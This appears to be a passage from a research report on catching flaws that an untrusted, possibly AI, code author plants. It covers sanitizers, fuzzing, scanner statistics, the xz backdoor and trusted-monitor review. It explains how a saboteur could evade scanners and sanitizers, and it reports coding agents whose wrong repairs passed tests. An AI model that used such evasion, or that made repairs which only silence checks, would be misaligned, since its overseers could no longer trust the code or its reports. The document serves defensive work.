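Other APAC teams built tools that help an analyst search for malicious code without proving that there is none. MIT's *DroidSafe* (2016) describes a tool that lists the flows from sensitive sources to sinks for an analyst to judge. On 24 red-team apps with planted data leaks, DroidSafe reported all 69 malicious flows. An earlier tool, FlowDroid with the IccTA extension, reported six, mainly because its model of Android was less complete.

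DroidSafe reported 3,269 flows in total, so about one in 47 was malicious. One app had two reported flows, one of them malicious, while another had 918, three of them malicious. Many of the non-malicious flows were part of an app's normal work, such as a map sending the user's location to its own server. MIT didn't check how many of the remaining flows were real.

All 24 apps contained leaks of the type that DroidSafe tracks, so its perfect recall doesn't show how well it would detect other malware. MIT also developed the tool during the program that produced these apps, which may have improved its results. DroidSafe is also not fully sound, since it can miss flows through code written in other languages or through functions that a program selects while running.

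Iowa State University's *Comprehension-Driven Program Analysis (CPA) for Malware Detection in Android Phones* (2015) gives results for a process that relies more on the analyst. Santhanam, Holland and colleagues describe the process in *Interactive Visualization Toolbox to Detect Sophisticated Android Malware*. The tool first maps how data and control move through an app and between the app and Android. The analyst uses the map to form a hypothesis, such as "this calculator sends private data to the internet", and looks for evidence in the code. If the evidence refutes it, the analyst tries another hypothesis.

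| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Apps examined | 77 | 28 |
| Apps with planted malware | 62 | 25 |
| Planted malware identified | 57 (92%) | 18 (72%) |
| Average time per app | 1.1 hours | 9.2 hours |

DARPA wanted teams to miss less than 30% of the malicious apps in Phase I and less than 5% in Phase II. Iowa State missed 8% in Phase I and 28% in Phase II. (It reports 6% and 25% because it divides by all apps, including harmless ones.) The red teams had moved from simple data leaks to malware that blended in with each app's purpose. In almost every Phase II miss, the analysts hadn't thought of the right hypothesis. They often found something else malicious or dangerous, and reported 35 such problems that the red teams hadn't intended.

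Even the 72% is probably higher than a reviewer could expect in practice. In the last round, the analysts knew that all 14 apps were malicious, and they found the planted malware in 13. In the rest of Phase II they didn't know which apps were malicious, and found it in only five of 11. One of those rounds had a five-hour limit, which also hurt their results. In addition, the analysts could ask a referee whether they had found the intended malware, so they knew when to keep looking.

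Language models may now be able to suggest some hypotheses that those analysts missed. *SoK* (2026) reviews DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. Systems from seven teams used language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in 53 C and Java projects, working for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, or at most about $2,500 per project. This makes a wide search affordable for important software, but a search that finds nothing still doesn't prove the code is safe.

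#### STAC: flaws in the use of time and memory

DARPA's next program of this kind, which began in April 2015 and was planned to last four years, covered some of what IFT had left out. DARPA's *Space Time Analysis for Cybersecurity* (STAC) describes a similar contest, in which some teams planted vulnerabilities and research teams used new tools to look for them. A control team applied existing methods as a baseline, and a separate organization ran the events and measured the results.

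STAC covered algorithmic complexity and side-channel attacks, according to BBN (2019), one of the companies that built the test programs. In an algorithmic complexity attack, a carefully chosen input makes a program use far more time or memory than normal. In STAC's side channels, a program's use of time or memory reveals a secret. CyberPoint, another of the companies, wrote Java programs with both types of flaw and reported how effective they were.

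Neither type needs a forbidden copy of data, so a checker like IFT wouldn't report either. Complexity flaws are still hard to find, which *ShadowProbe* (2026) attributes to subtle interactions between a program's structure, its inputs and the functions it calls. Its method uses a language model to help find candidates, then takes measurements to confirm them.

### Where a proof can fail

Iowa State's analysts concluded that "coming up with the right theorem is itself the difficult part". The same problem limits sound checkers, because a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The earlier invoice function would pass a check that only logged-in users can delete invoices, even where the owner's policy is stricter.

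A project can also set stricter requirements. Delaitre and colleagues mention a scale from the technology company Thales that runs from using a restricted programming language to proving that the software meets a complete formal specification. MIT worked toward the upper end by using a theorem prover on simple Android apps to try to prove, for example, that a calculator gives correct answers. MIT also gives the example of a route planner that leads a platoon into danger in one particular area. Ruling this out takes a proof that the planner meets a specification of correct routes, because an information-flow proof wouldn't cover it. Someone has to write that specification, and it shouldn't be an untrusted author.

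The proof also depends on library models. Ernst and colleagues labeled 10,470 Android library methods by hand, and IFT assumes those labels are correct. If a label is wrong, IFT may accept a forbidden flow without a warning. MIT tried a tool that identifies sources and sinks automatically, but it was not a safe substitute, because its lists omitted 53% of the source calls and 32% of the sink calls involved in the planted leaks. A project should therefore prevent a code author from changing the library labels, as it should with a scanner's settings.

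Exceptions are another weak point. The 11 apps needed 26 of them, or just under three per 1,000 lines, for flows that IFT couldn't verify but the developer considered safe. The developer has to justify each exception in writing, and Ernst and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could write a misleading justification. Their audit hardly tested this risk, because the only malicious app among the 11, which the auditors rejected after five minutes, contained no exceptions.

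A reviewer can reduce the number of exceptions by first asking an untrusted author who requests one to rewrite the code so that it passes without it. When MIT tried to verify memory safety in widely used C programs, a fairly simple change to the code was often enough for its tool to complete the proof. An AI author can usually produce a rewrite with little effort. If several attempts still need the same exception, the reviewer should examine that flow closely.

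## Running the code under compiler sanitizers

A compiler sanitizer needs little more than an extra compiler option and a test run, while a proof takes labels, setup and sometimes rewritten code. But the sanitizer's result covers only the inputs tested, whereas a proof covers every input.

### How AddressSanitizer catches an overflow

This C function copies a product code into an array with room for ten characters:

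```c
void check_code(const char *input, int length) {
    char code[10];
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        code[i] = input[i];      /* nothing limits length to 10 */
    look_up(code, length);
}
```

If `length` is 11, the last write goes one byte past the end of `code`. An ordinary build may keep running without an error, because the program is usually allowed to write to the memory next to the array.

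Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) describes the tool's two building blocks. Shadow memory is a record of which bytes the program may use, and redzones are guard zones between objects, which it may not touch. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer: A Fast Address Sanity Checker*, present the original design, which they developed at Google. It catches the overflow in four steps:

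1. The compiler puts a redzone of at least 32 bytes on each side of `code`.
2. When the function starts, added instructions mark the array and its redzones in shadow memory. Each shadow byte describes eight bytes of the program's memory. A 0 means that the program may use all eight, a number from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative number means that it may use none. The first eight bytes of `code` get a 0. The next group gets a 2, because the array's last two bytes are in it and the rest is redzone.
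3. Before each write, more added instructions look up the shadow byte. `code[9]` is the second byte in its group, and the program may use two, so the write goes ahead.
4. `code[10]` is the third byte in that group. The check fails, and AddressSanitizer stops the program and prints a report.

The lookup is fast because the program finds the shadow byte by dividing the address by eight and adding a fixed number.

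AddressSanitizer also replaces the functions that allocate and free memory. When the program frees a block, the tool marks it as unusable and puts it in a queue to delay its reuse. If the program then accesses the block through an old pointer, the tool reports an error.

These mechanisms miss some errors. A write that jumps over a redzone may land in another valid object, as when a program writes to position 500 of a 100-byte array. Freed memory eventually leaves the queue, so an old pointer may then refer to a new object. And because redzones lie between objects, an overflow from one field of a record into the next doesn't cross one. Larger redzones and a longer queue reduce the first two problems but use more memory.

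AddressSanitizer typically makes a program run about half as fast. LLVM warns against including it in released software because it wasn't designed to withstand attacks and may make the program less secure. Users therefore run a different build from the one the project tested. Some source code can also be set to compile only when AddressSanitizer is on, or only when it is off. This can be legitimate, but a reviewer should read both versions because the sanitizer checks only one.

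### What the other sanitizers check

Three more sanitizers cover errors that AddressSanitizer doesn't look for. Their documentation pages are LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* and LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*.

| Sanitizer | What it reports | Typical slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Use of memory outside an object or after the program has freed it | 2× |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Operations with no defined result in C or C++, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer | Small |
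| MemorySanitizer | Decisions or memory accesses that depend on memory the program never set | 3× |
| ThreadSanitizer | Data races, in which threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it | 5× to 15× |

By default, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer prints a report after most failed checks and lets the program continue, so a test can pass while the report goes unread in a log. A project can configure it to stop the program instead. Its standard group of checks also omits some operations that are legal but often mistakes, such as unsigned integer overflow or a conversion that cuts off part of a number. MemorySanitizer may raise false alarms unless the compiler adds checks to all the program's code, including its libraries.

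None of the four sanitizers can detect a missing permission check. A C version of the earlier invoice function would let one customer delete another's invoices without triggering a report, because every step would be a valid use of memory, numbers and threads. They also can't detect a secret password that opens every account, or an encryption key that is too short.

Run-time checks for other languages can cover more than memory, including whether an input reaches a shell or a file outside the intended folder. Developers can also write checks for their own project, such as one that stops a test build whenever the program deletes an invoice that doesn't belong to the current user. Every test would then also check that policy, provided that someone other than the code's author wrote the check.

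### Inputs and rare triggers

Every call to `check_code` runs the faulty line, but AddressSanitizer reports nothing until a call passes a length above 10. A project's own tests may never make such a call. Fuzzers make one more likely by running the program on generated inputs, often millions of them.

Suppose a fraction p of all possible inputs triggers a flaw. The chance that at least one of N random inputs triggers it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or approximately 1 − e^(−pN) when p is small.

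| Inputs that trigger the flaw | Chance of a hit in a billion random inputs | Inputs needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2¹⁶ (65,536) | Almost 100% | 45,000 |
| 1 in 2³² (4.3 billion) | 21% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) | 1 in 18 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The flaw in the middle row is triggered only by one particular four-byte value. At 10,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer tries a billion inputs in about 28 hours, so a project could find this flaw by running one for a few days. At that speed, it would take about 40 million years to have an even chance of finding the flaw in the last row.

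Most modern fuzzers use coverage guidance to do better than random guessing. They record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and change those further. Suppose the program compares the four-byte value one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Each correct byte then takes the program one comparison further, so the fuzzer can find the bytes separately. This takes about 1,024 attempts on average (4 × 256) if the fuzzer always changes the right byte, or about a million if it changes a randomly chosen byte of a 1,000-byte input.

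If the program compares all four bytes at once, an input with three correct bytes reaches no more code than an input with none, so coverage guidance doesn't help. Some fuzzers therefore split such comparisons into smaller ones. Others use a dictionary, which can include constants copied from the program.

Symbolic execution solves for the input instead of guessing it. It treats the input as a set of unknowns, follows a path through the program and collects the conditions the input must meet to take that path. A solver then looks for values that satisfy them all. If the condition is that x + 7 equals a certain number, the solver finds x immediately, even if x has 2⁶⁴ possible values. But the number of paths can double with every branch, and solvers can't reverse every calculation.

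A rare trigger helps an evasive author because they already know the input that works, while a tester has to search for it. But the trigger condition is still in the source code, so a reviewer can ask what legitimate input would meet it. A reviewer can also ask for a list of the changed lines that no test or fuzzing run reached, because the absence of sanitizer reports is no evidence about those lines.

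### Fuzzers on injected and real flaws

For *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected flaws, using more than 80 years of processor time. Most of the flaws came from LAVA, which inserts flaws that make a program fail when part of its input has a particular value.

In one set of 24-hour experiments, AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, found 15 of 861 injected flaws, but 655 when given a dictionary of constants taken from the programs. QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, found the most flaws in 10 of the 16 programs that came from a bug-finding competition.

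Making the trigger more complicated did not make the flaw as hard to find as its designers intended. One flaw in tcpdump, a network analyzer, required the product of two input values, minus a third, to equal a constant. Some fuzzers simplified the problem by setting the first two values to zero. Angora, which tracks how input bytes affect the program's conditions, typically found the flaw in under two minutes. AFL found it only in week-long experiments, after about three days.

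Three of the programs also had at least 50 publicly known accidental flaws between them, and the fuzzers found none of those. Much of this failure came from the setup. Most of the accidental flaws are visible only with AddressSanitizer, which Bundt and colleagues left off because the injected flaws crash the program without it. The known flaws in tcpdump also require command-line options that the experiments didn't use. This result is therefore better evidence for the value of sanitizers, and of testing all of a program's options, than for the difficulty of finding real flaws.

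The location of the flaws suggests that the accidental ones were harder to find than the injected ones. In these three programs, 172 of the 204 injected flaws were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour. In SQLite, by contrast, no fuzzer reached about a third of the code that runs when the known accidental flaws occur. Two of the flaws in `file`, a program that identifies file types, could be detected without AddressSanitizer, but to reach them the fuzzers would have had to get through at least two functions outside the code they easily reached. Improved fuzzers later found three of the four known flaws in `file`, though no 24-hour run found more than one.

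Injected flaws have unrealistic triggers too, but these don't always make the flaws easier to find. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,669 artificial flaws with 80 real memory-corruption flaws.

| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Cyber Grand Challenge | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a signed 32-bit number | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
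| Comparisons with a single character | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Program transforms the input first | 0% | 8% | 40% | 62% |

LAVA-M is the best-known set of flaws made with LAVA, and Rode0day is the competition that supplied 16 of Bundt and colleagues' programs. A fuzzer can guess a single character much more easily than a 32-bit number, so in this respect the real flaws are easier to find. But real programs more often change the input before they use it, for example by converting text to a number, which makes the right input harder to work out. Many real flaws also require the program to be in a particular state, such as having already freed the memory it is about to use.

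Geng and colleagues changed the flaws in one LAVA-M program to resemble real ones more closely, then ran AFL on it five times for five hours each. Realistic comparisons made the flaws much easier to find. Transforming the input as well made them harder to find again, but AFL still recorded significantly more crashes than on the original version.

LAVA has to place its flaws along a path that a known input takes through the program, but a person or an AI model can plant a flaw in rarely used code and write a special input to reach and trigger it. Fuzzers therefore probably find evasive flaws less often than results on injected flaws suggest, at least when they have no information about which code to suspect.

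### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether language models could make this search more effective. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 (86%) of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities in the August 2025 final and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and repaired 25%. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it.

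For comparison, *SoK* ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws, with up to six hours and 16 processor cores for each test program.

| | Flaws | Found by ordinary fuzzing | Found only by the teams' systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing did much worse on Java, partly because the Java programs needed inputs with a more complicated structure, such as valid XML. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The two C flaws that nobody found needed inputs that had been encoded or encrypted in several steps.

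*SoK* mainly credits language models for finding the 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. The models could read the code that checks an input's format and write inputs that passed. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the systems a particular code change. The changes that contained planted flaws ranged from 163 to about 1,400 lines. The systems could study the change and work backward to an input that triggered the flaw. This is encouraging for anyone reviewing an untrusted author's code, because the reviewer also knows which lines are new. A model that reads the condition for triggering a flaw may easily find an input that meets it, even if random inputs almost never would.

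However, the 86% isn't an estimate for evasive flaws. The organizers based most of the vulnerabilities on past ones and didn't design them to escape a particular tool. They made many of the C flaws easy to find so they could test how well the systems repaired them. At least three flaws were backdoors with a label that revealed them. Every scored project also came with test programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to selected parts of the code, and fuzzing can't find a flaw in a part that no test program calls. On the other hand, several teams' systems broke down during the final, and language models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities.

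#### Misses despite the right input

A system can run the right input and still miss the flaw. In dav1d, a video decoder, the planted flaw was a signed integer overflow, which UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports and AddressSanitizer doesn't. Several teams had included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but only one handled the flaw correctly. A flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. Systems that ran each input once to confirm a crash discarded correct findings, while the organizers' check ran each input 100 times.

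A project can look for such problems by planting one known flaw for each sanitizer it uses, as it can for the rules of a static scanner. It should also run important inputs more than once in the same process, because some errors depend on what the program has already done.

#### Repairs that stop the report

A sanitizer report, like a scanner alert, can disappear without the flaw being properly repaired. *SoK* describes an experiment in which two coding agents, using a language model from early 2025, received the input that triggered each flaw and the sanitizer's report. Many of their repairs passed every automatic check: the program compiled, the input no longer triggered an error, and the project's tests passed. Experts who read these repairs judged 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%) to be wrong.

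Some of the wrong repairs stopped the crash but left its cause in place. Others blocked one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. The agents had no reason to deceive anyone, so a dishonest author could probably produce such a repair at least as easily. Two teams in the final briefly ran a fuzzer on the repaired program to look for inputs that still caused an error. This takes a few minutes and is a sensible addition to rerunning the original attack, but it doesn't replace reading the repair.

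### The xz Utils backdoor

All the planted flaws described so far came from tests, but the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of data compression tools for Linux and other systems, was a real attack. On March 29, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained hostile code. The code affected the SSH server, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines.

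Over the preceding weeks, Freund had noticed two odd symptoms on computers running Debian's development version. SSH logins used a lot of processor time, and Valgrind reported errors. Like AddressSanitizer, Valgrind checks how a program uses memory, but it works on the compiled program without needing the source code or a special build.

A dynamic tool had therefore produced a signal, but the explanation came from the account that was adding the hostile code. *Re* (Delalande, 2024), a reply on the same mailing list, quotes Freund's account. The committer (the person whose account made the changes) wrote about "fixes" on various mailing lists, and the attack code was adjusted to go with them. Freund concluded that the committer was either directly involved or had suffered a severe break-in, but he thought those messages made a break-in less likely.

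Freund found the backdoor by investigating its symptoms, which were memory errors reported by Valgrind and slow logins. Memory errors can have many innocent causes, and sanitizers don't check for slow logins. A backdoor that used memory correctly and ran faster might have produced neither symptom. Backdoors without symptoms are also less likely to become public, so this case can't show how often dynamic tools catch backdoors.

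Even so, the case supports two precautions. When new code causes a memory error, someone other than its author should find the cause before accepting a fix, even if the fix stops the error. A project should also build and test from the same files it releases. Part of the xz backdoor was only in the release archives, so a scanner or sanitizer run on the public repository would have checked a different program from the one users installed.

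## What an alert or a clean scan is worth

A reviewer looking at an alert needs to know the chance that the change contains a planted flaw. The reviewer can calculate it with Bayes' rule from the scanner's recall, its false alarm rate and how common planted flaws are.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If one change in 1,000 contains a planted flaw, the odds are 1 to 999. A scan changes them as follows:

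odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a result occurs on changes with planted flaws than on harmless ones:

- For an alert, it is recall ÷ false alarm rate.
- For a clean scan, it is (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate).

A ratio above 1 makes a planted flaw more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

*Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016) gives the example of an analyzer that is right 99% of the time for both correct and faulty programs. If 1% of programs are correct, the odds that a program is correct start at 1 to 99. A "correct" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, so a program that passes has only a 50% chance of being correct.

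An alert multiplies the odds that a program is flawed by the scanner's likelihood ratio, which can be calculated from the scanner's precision and the share of programs that are flawed. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test on programs written by GPT-4o, a CodeQL alert raised the chance of a flaw from 39% to 67%. The odds rose from about 0.64 to 2.0, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Semgrep's ratio was about 1.7. If only one program in 1,000 had been vulnerable, a CodeQL alert with the same ratio would have been correct about 0.3% of the time.

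### Ten planted flaws in 10,000 changes

Suppose a project receives 10,000 code changes, 10 of which contain planted flaws, and its scanner flags 5% of the rest. Some of the alerts on the rest may point to honest mistakes, which are worth acting on but aren't evidence of sabotage.

The table compares a recall of 29%, the average on the flaws that NIST's evaluators injected into Wireshark, with an assumed recall of 3% after the person inserting the flaws has learned to evade the scanner.

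| | 29% recall | 3% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws with an alert | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Harmless changes with an alert | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a planted flaw after an alert | 0.58% | 0.06% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean scan | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Chance of a planted flaw after a clean scan | 0.075% | 0.102% |

Before the scan, a change has a 0.1% chance of containing a planted flaw. If the scanner has 29% recall, an alert raises that chance almost sixfold, but about 172 of every 173 alerts are still on harmless changes. A clean scan lowers the chance by only a quarter.

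At 3% recall, the scanner flags harmless code at a higher rate than planted flaws, so an alert makes a planted flaw less likely. A project still shouldn't treat flagged changes as safer, because whoever wrote the change partly controls the ratio of these two rates and could change it again.

An alert would make a planted flaw more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeded 999. At 29% recall, the scanner could raise no more than about three false alarms in the 10,000 changes. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting network intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the problem persists and that researchers should study false alarms as closely as correct ones.

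### A budget of 100 reviews

Suppose that reviewers have time to read only 100 of the 10,000 changes closely, and that they recognize any planted flaw they read. The table gives the average number of planted flaws they would catch.

| Changes reviewed | 29% recall | 3% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with alerts | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 with alerts, 50 chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.08 |

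On these averages alone, the project should spend the whole budget on alerts unless it is at least 92% sure that evasion has cut recall to 3%. But this calculation assumes the author's behavior is fixed. If the project reviews only flagged changes, an author who gets a clean scan faces no review, which makes evasion more attractive. A random sample of 100 gives every change a 1% chance of review, which the author can't lower by revising the code. Reviewing changes without alerts can also reveal what the scanner misses.

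Part of the review budget should therefore go to changes without alerts, and probably a larger part if the author can see the scanner's output. A 1% chance of review is a weak deterrent, but the project can concentrate these reviews on changes where a planted flaw would do the most damage. If 200 of the 10,000 changes affect permissions or cryptography, 50 reviews would cover a quarter of them.

The measured benefit of following alerts is also smaller than this example might suggest. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) examined 815 commits (code changes) that contributed to real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The study simulated a reviewer who reads only a quarter of the changed code, starting either at the top or with the functions that a scanner had flagged. Starting with flagged functions increased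 recall by at most about 6% and precision by at most 12%, compared with reading from top to bottom. All these commits were known to be flawed, however, so the test doesn't measure how well alerts distinguish flawed commits from harmless ones.

### How often real changes trigger alerts

The 5% false alarm rate was an assumption. Planted flaws are presumably rare, so the share of all changes that trigger an alert is a good estimate of the rate on changes without a planted flaw. Several researchers have measured that share with Semgrep.

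In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned the code before and after 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants and found that 5,142 commits (1.7%) introduced at least one security finding. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) did the same for 675 pull requests in which AI agents worked on security. Of these, 104 (15.4%) introduced a finding, including one that introduced 109 findings.

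The ninefold difference probably has several causes. Security work often involves risky operations, and one pull request can contain several commits. Liu and colleagues also counted only findings on changed lines, in production code written in three languages.

| Share of harmless changes with an alert | Chance of a planted flaw after an alert, 29% recall | Same, 3% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.18% |
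| 5% | 0.58% | 0.06% |
| 15.4% | 0.19% | 0.02% |

At the lowest rate of alerts on ordinary code, an alert is still weak evidence of an inserted vulnerability, even at 3% recall. But a scanner that rarely flags ordinary code may also have low recall, so a project should measure both rates with the same tool and rules.

Larger changes are more likely to trigger an alert by chance. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counted new Semgrep findings in commits by developers who use coding agents. It found 0.12 per 1,000 added lines when people wrote all the code, and 0.47 when agents wrote at least 99% of it. At the higher rate, a 100-line change has up to a 5% chance of triggering an alert, and a 1,000-line change has about a 37% chance if findings occur independently, or less if they cluster.

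Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a much smaller gap between agents and people after adjusting for the repository and the type of file. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many findings per line as people, and 1.51 times as many high-severity findings. Instead of relying on these figures, a project can scan its own past changes and compare each new alert with the alert rate for changes of similar size from the same kind of author.

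#### Alerts on vulnerable and repaired code

Even if a scanner rarely alerts on ordinary changes, the flaw may not be what triggered a given alert. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran scanners on about 20,000 versions of C and C++ programs, half vulnerable and half repaired. They counted any alert in the files that the repair had changed.

| | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Likelihood ratio |
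|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.94 |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.97 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.97 |
| Infer 1.2 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 2.0 |
| Infer 1.3 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.96 |

CodeQL's recall almost tripled between the two releases, but its false alarms did too, so its alerts were no better at separating vulnerable code from repaired code. Only Infer 1.2 clearly did better than chance, and its successor lost that advantage.

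Comparing a vulnerable file with its repaired version is a hard test for a scanner, because the repaired file keeps all the unrelated code that triggered alerts before. Alerts might be better at separating vulnerable files from ordinary ones. Even so, an alert alone seems to be very weak evidence of a particular flaw, and a reviewer needs to check whether it describes a plausible attack at that place in the code.

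Calculating a separate ratio for each rule also helps. In Tang and colleagues' test, one general-purpose rule produced 63% of the Semgrep findings that counted. If a rule like that flags half of all files, its alerts will obscure those from a rule that rarely flags harmless code.

### Combining two scanners

Bayes' rule can be applied to several scans in turn, with the odds after one scan becoming the starting odds for the next. Multiplying two scanners' published likelihood ratios is correct only if their results are independent among flawed changes and also among harmless ones. If the second scanner tends to miss the same flaws as the first, its clean scan adds little to the first one's, and multiplying the ratios counts much of the same evidence twice.

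Firouzi and Ghafari's figures for CodeQL and Semgrep allow a check:

| Result | Vulnerable programs | Secure programs | Actual ratio | Product of separate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alert | 30% | 6% | 5 | 5 |
| Both scans are clean | 42% | 64% | 0.66 | 0.50 |

A clean Semgrep scan has a ratio of 0.67. Adding a clean CodeQL scan lowers it only to 0.66, whereas multiplying the two scans' separate ratios would imply that together they halve the odds. For alerts, multiplying happens to be about right. The tools flagged the same vulnerable programs more often than independence would predict, but they also shared more false alarms, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

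The error can grow as a project adds tools. Charoenwet and colleagues ran five scanners on their commits. At the level of functions, the individual scanners flagged 4%, 25%, 33%, 46% and 52% of the commits. If their misses had been independent, about 12.5% of the commits would have escaped all five, but 22% did. The 78% flagged by at least one scanner overstates detection, because any warning in a vulnerable function counted, and at least 76% of those warnings were unrelated to the vulnerability. When the warning had to match the broad type of flaw, CodeQL's share fell from 46% to 11%.

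Evasion can strengthen the dependence, as in the CodeQL test, where 53% of the evasive changes escaped all three analyzers. The second ratio should therefore be the second scanner's miss rate on flaws the first one missed, divided by its rate of clean scans on harmless changes the first one passed. A project has to test the tools on the same code to measure these rates.

A low overall correlation between tools doesn't show that their results are independent once it is known whether the code has a bug. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, assumes this independence to prove that combining several checks gives more information about bugs. Rajan measured correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 between four checks, but across buggy and correct code together, and acknowledges that this doesn't directly verify the assumption.

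### Estimating recall without real planted flaws

Almost no project has a collection of real sabotage to test its scanner on. Published rates are a poor substitute. Hermann and colleagues found that nearly all security analyzers are tested on custom benchmarks, and that the lack of known answers for real systems makes such rates hard to assess. A project can make its own estimate in three stages:

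1. Scan old versions of its own code that contained vulnerabilities which later became public. This gives recall on accidental flaws.
2. Rewrite the flaws that the scanner reported, keeping each one exploitable, and scan again, as Cao and colleagues did. This gives recall against an author who can't choose the flaw.
3. Ask a person or a model to plant flaws of their own choice in a separate copy of the code, with the same access to the scanner as the suspected author. This comes closest to recall on evasive flaws.

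The lowest of the three results is the safest to use for code by a distrusted author. It may still be too high, because a real saboteur could be more skilled or more patient than the testers.

The test scans should also match how the project uses the tool. A vulnerability may take shape over several commits, and Charoenwet and colleagues cite earlier research in which SQL injections took an average of 18 commits. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) therefore measures detection both on each contributing commit and on the whole codebase just before the fix. If a project scans only new changes, recall measured on the whole codebase may overstate how many vulnerabilities the tool will catch.

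Small tests leave wide margins of error. The table shows 95% confidence limits for recall, assuming that the test flaws are independent.

| Test flaws | Recall if the scanner reports 30% of them | Highest plausible recall if it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 17% to 48% | 10% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 3% |
| 300 | 25% to 35% | 1% |

If a scanner misses all of ten evasive flaws, its recall could still be 26%. With a 5% false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of an alert could be anywhere from 0 to about 5, so this result doesn't show whether an alert should raise suspicion. It would take 59 misses in a row to establish with 95% confidence that recall is below 5%. Near-copies of one flaw don't count as separate tests, because the scanner may miss them all for the same reason.

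A test needs enough correct programs to measure the false alarm rate precisely. Rajan's test had 99 programs, which gives a margin of about 9 percentage points on overall accuracy. But only 28 of them were correct, so the margin on the reported 50% false alarm rate is about 18 points. A shortage of correct programs is easier to fix than a shortage of planted flaws, since most projects have plenty of ordinary changes to test. If a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 ordinary changes, its false alarm rate is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%.

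A project can't realistically use reviews to estimate the remaining number, the share of changes with planted flaws. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen changes and find no planted flaw, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 30 times the 0.1% assumed here. The project has to choose this figure by judgment, and should repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower one before deciding how to divide its reviews.

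## Giving scanner findings to a model that reviews the code

A trusted monitor can read far more code than human reviewers can, so a project could have it read every alert and dismiss the false ones. The monitor could also use the alerts as clues while reviewing the whole change for flaws. Dismissing false alarms saves reviewers time, but it doesn't help when a flaw evades the scanner and raises no alert. The monitor then has to find the flaw by reading the code.

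### The alert, its path or a number

The simplest option is to give the monitor the raw alert, which consists of the rule's name, a message and a line number. This works with any scanner and takes up little of the prompt, but the reported line often isn't enough to show whether the alert is correct. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CodeQL reports an SQL injection because a visitor's text goes into a list and an item from that list goes into a database query. The alert is false because the program always takes out an item with fixed, harmless text, but a model can work this out only if it sees the list operations.

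The ZeroFalse system therefore adds the code at every step of the alert's path from source to sink, along with the lines between steps in the same function. It also adds 10 to 20 short rules for the type of flaw, which list risky patterns, safe patterns and operations that people often mistake for sanitization. The prompt ends with a checklist and a fixed format for the answer, and it tells the model to ignore any instructions in the code.

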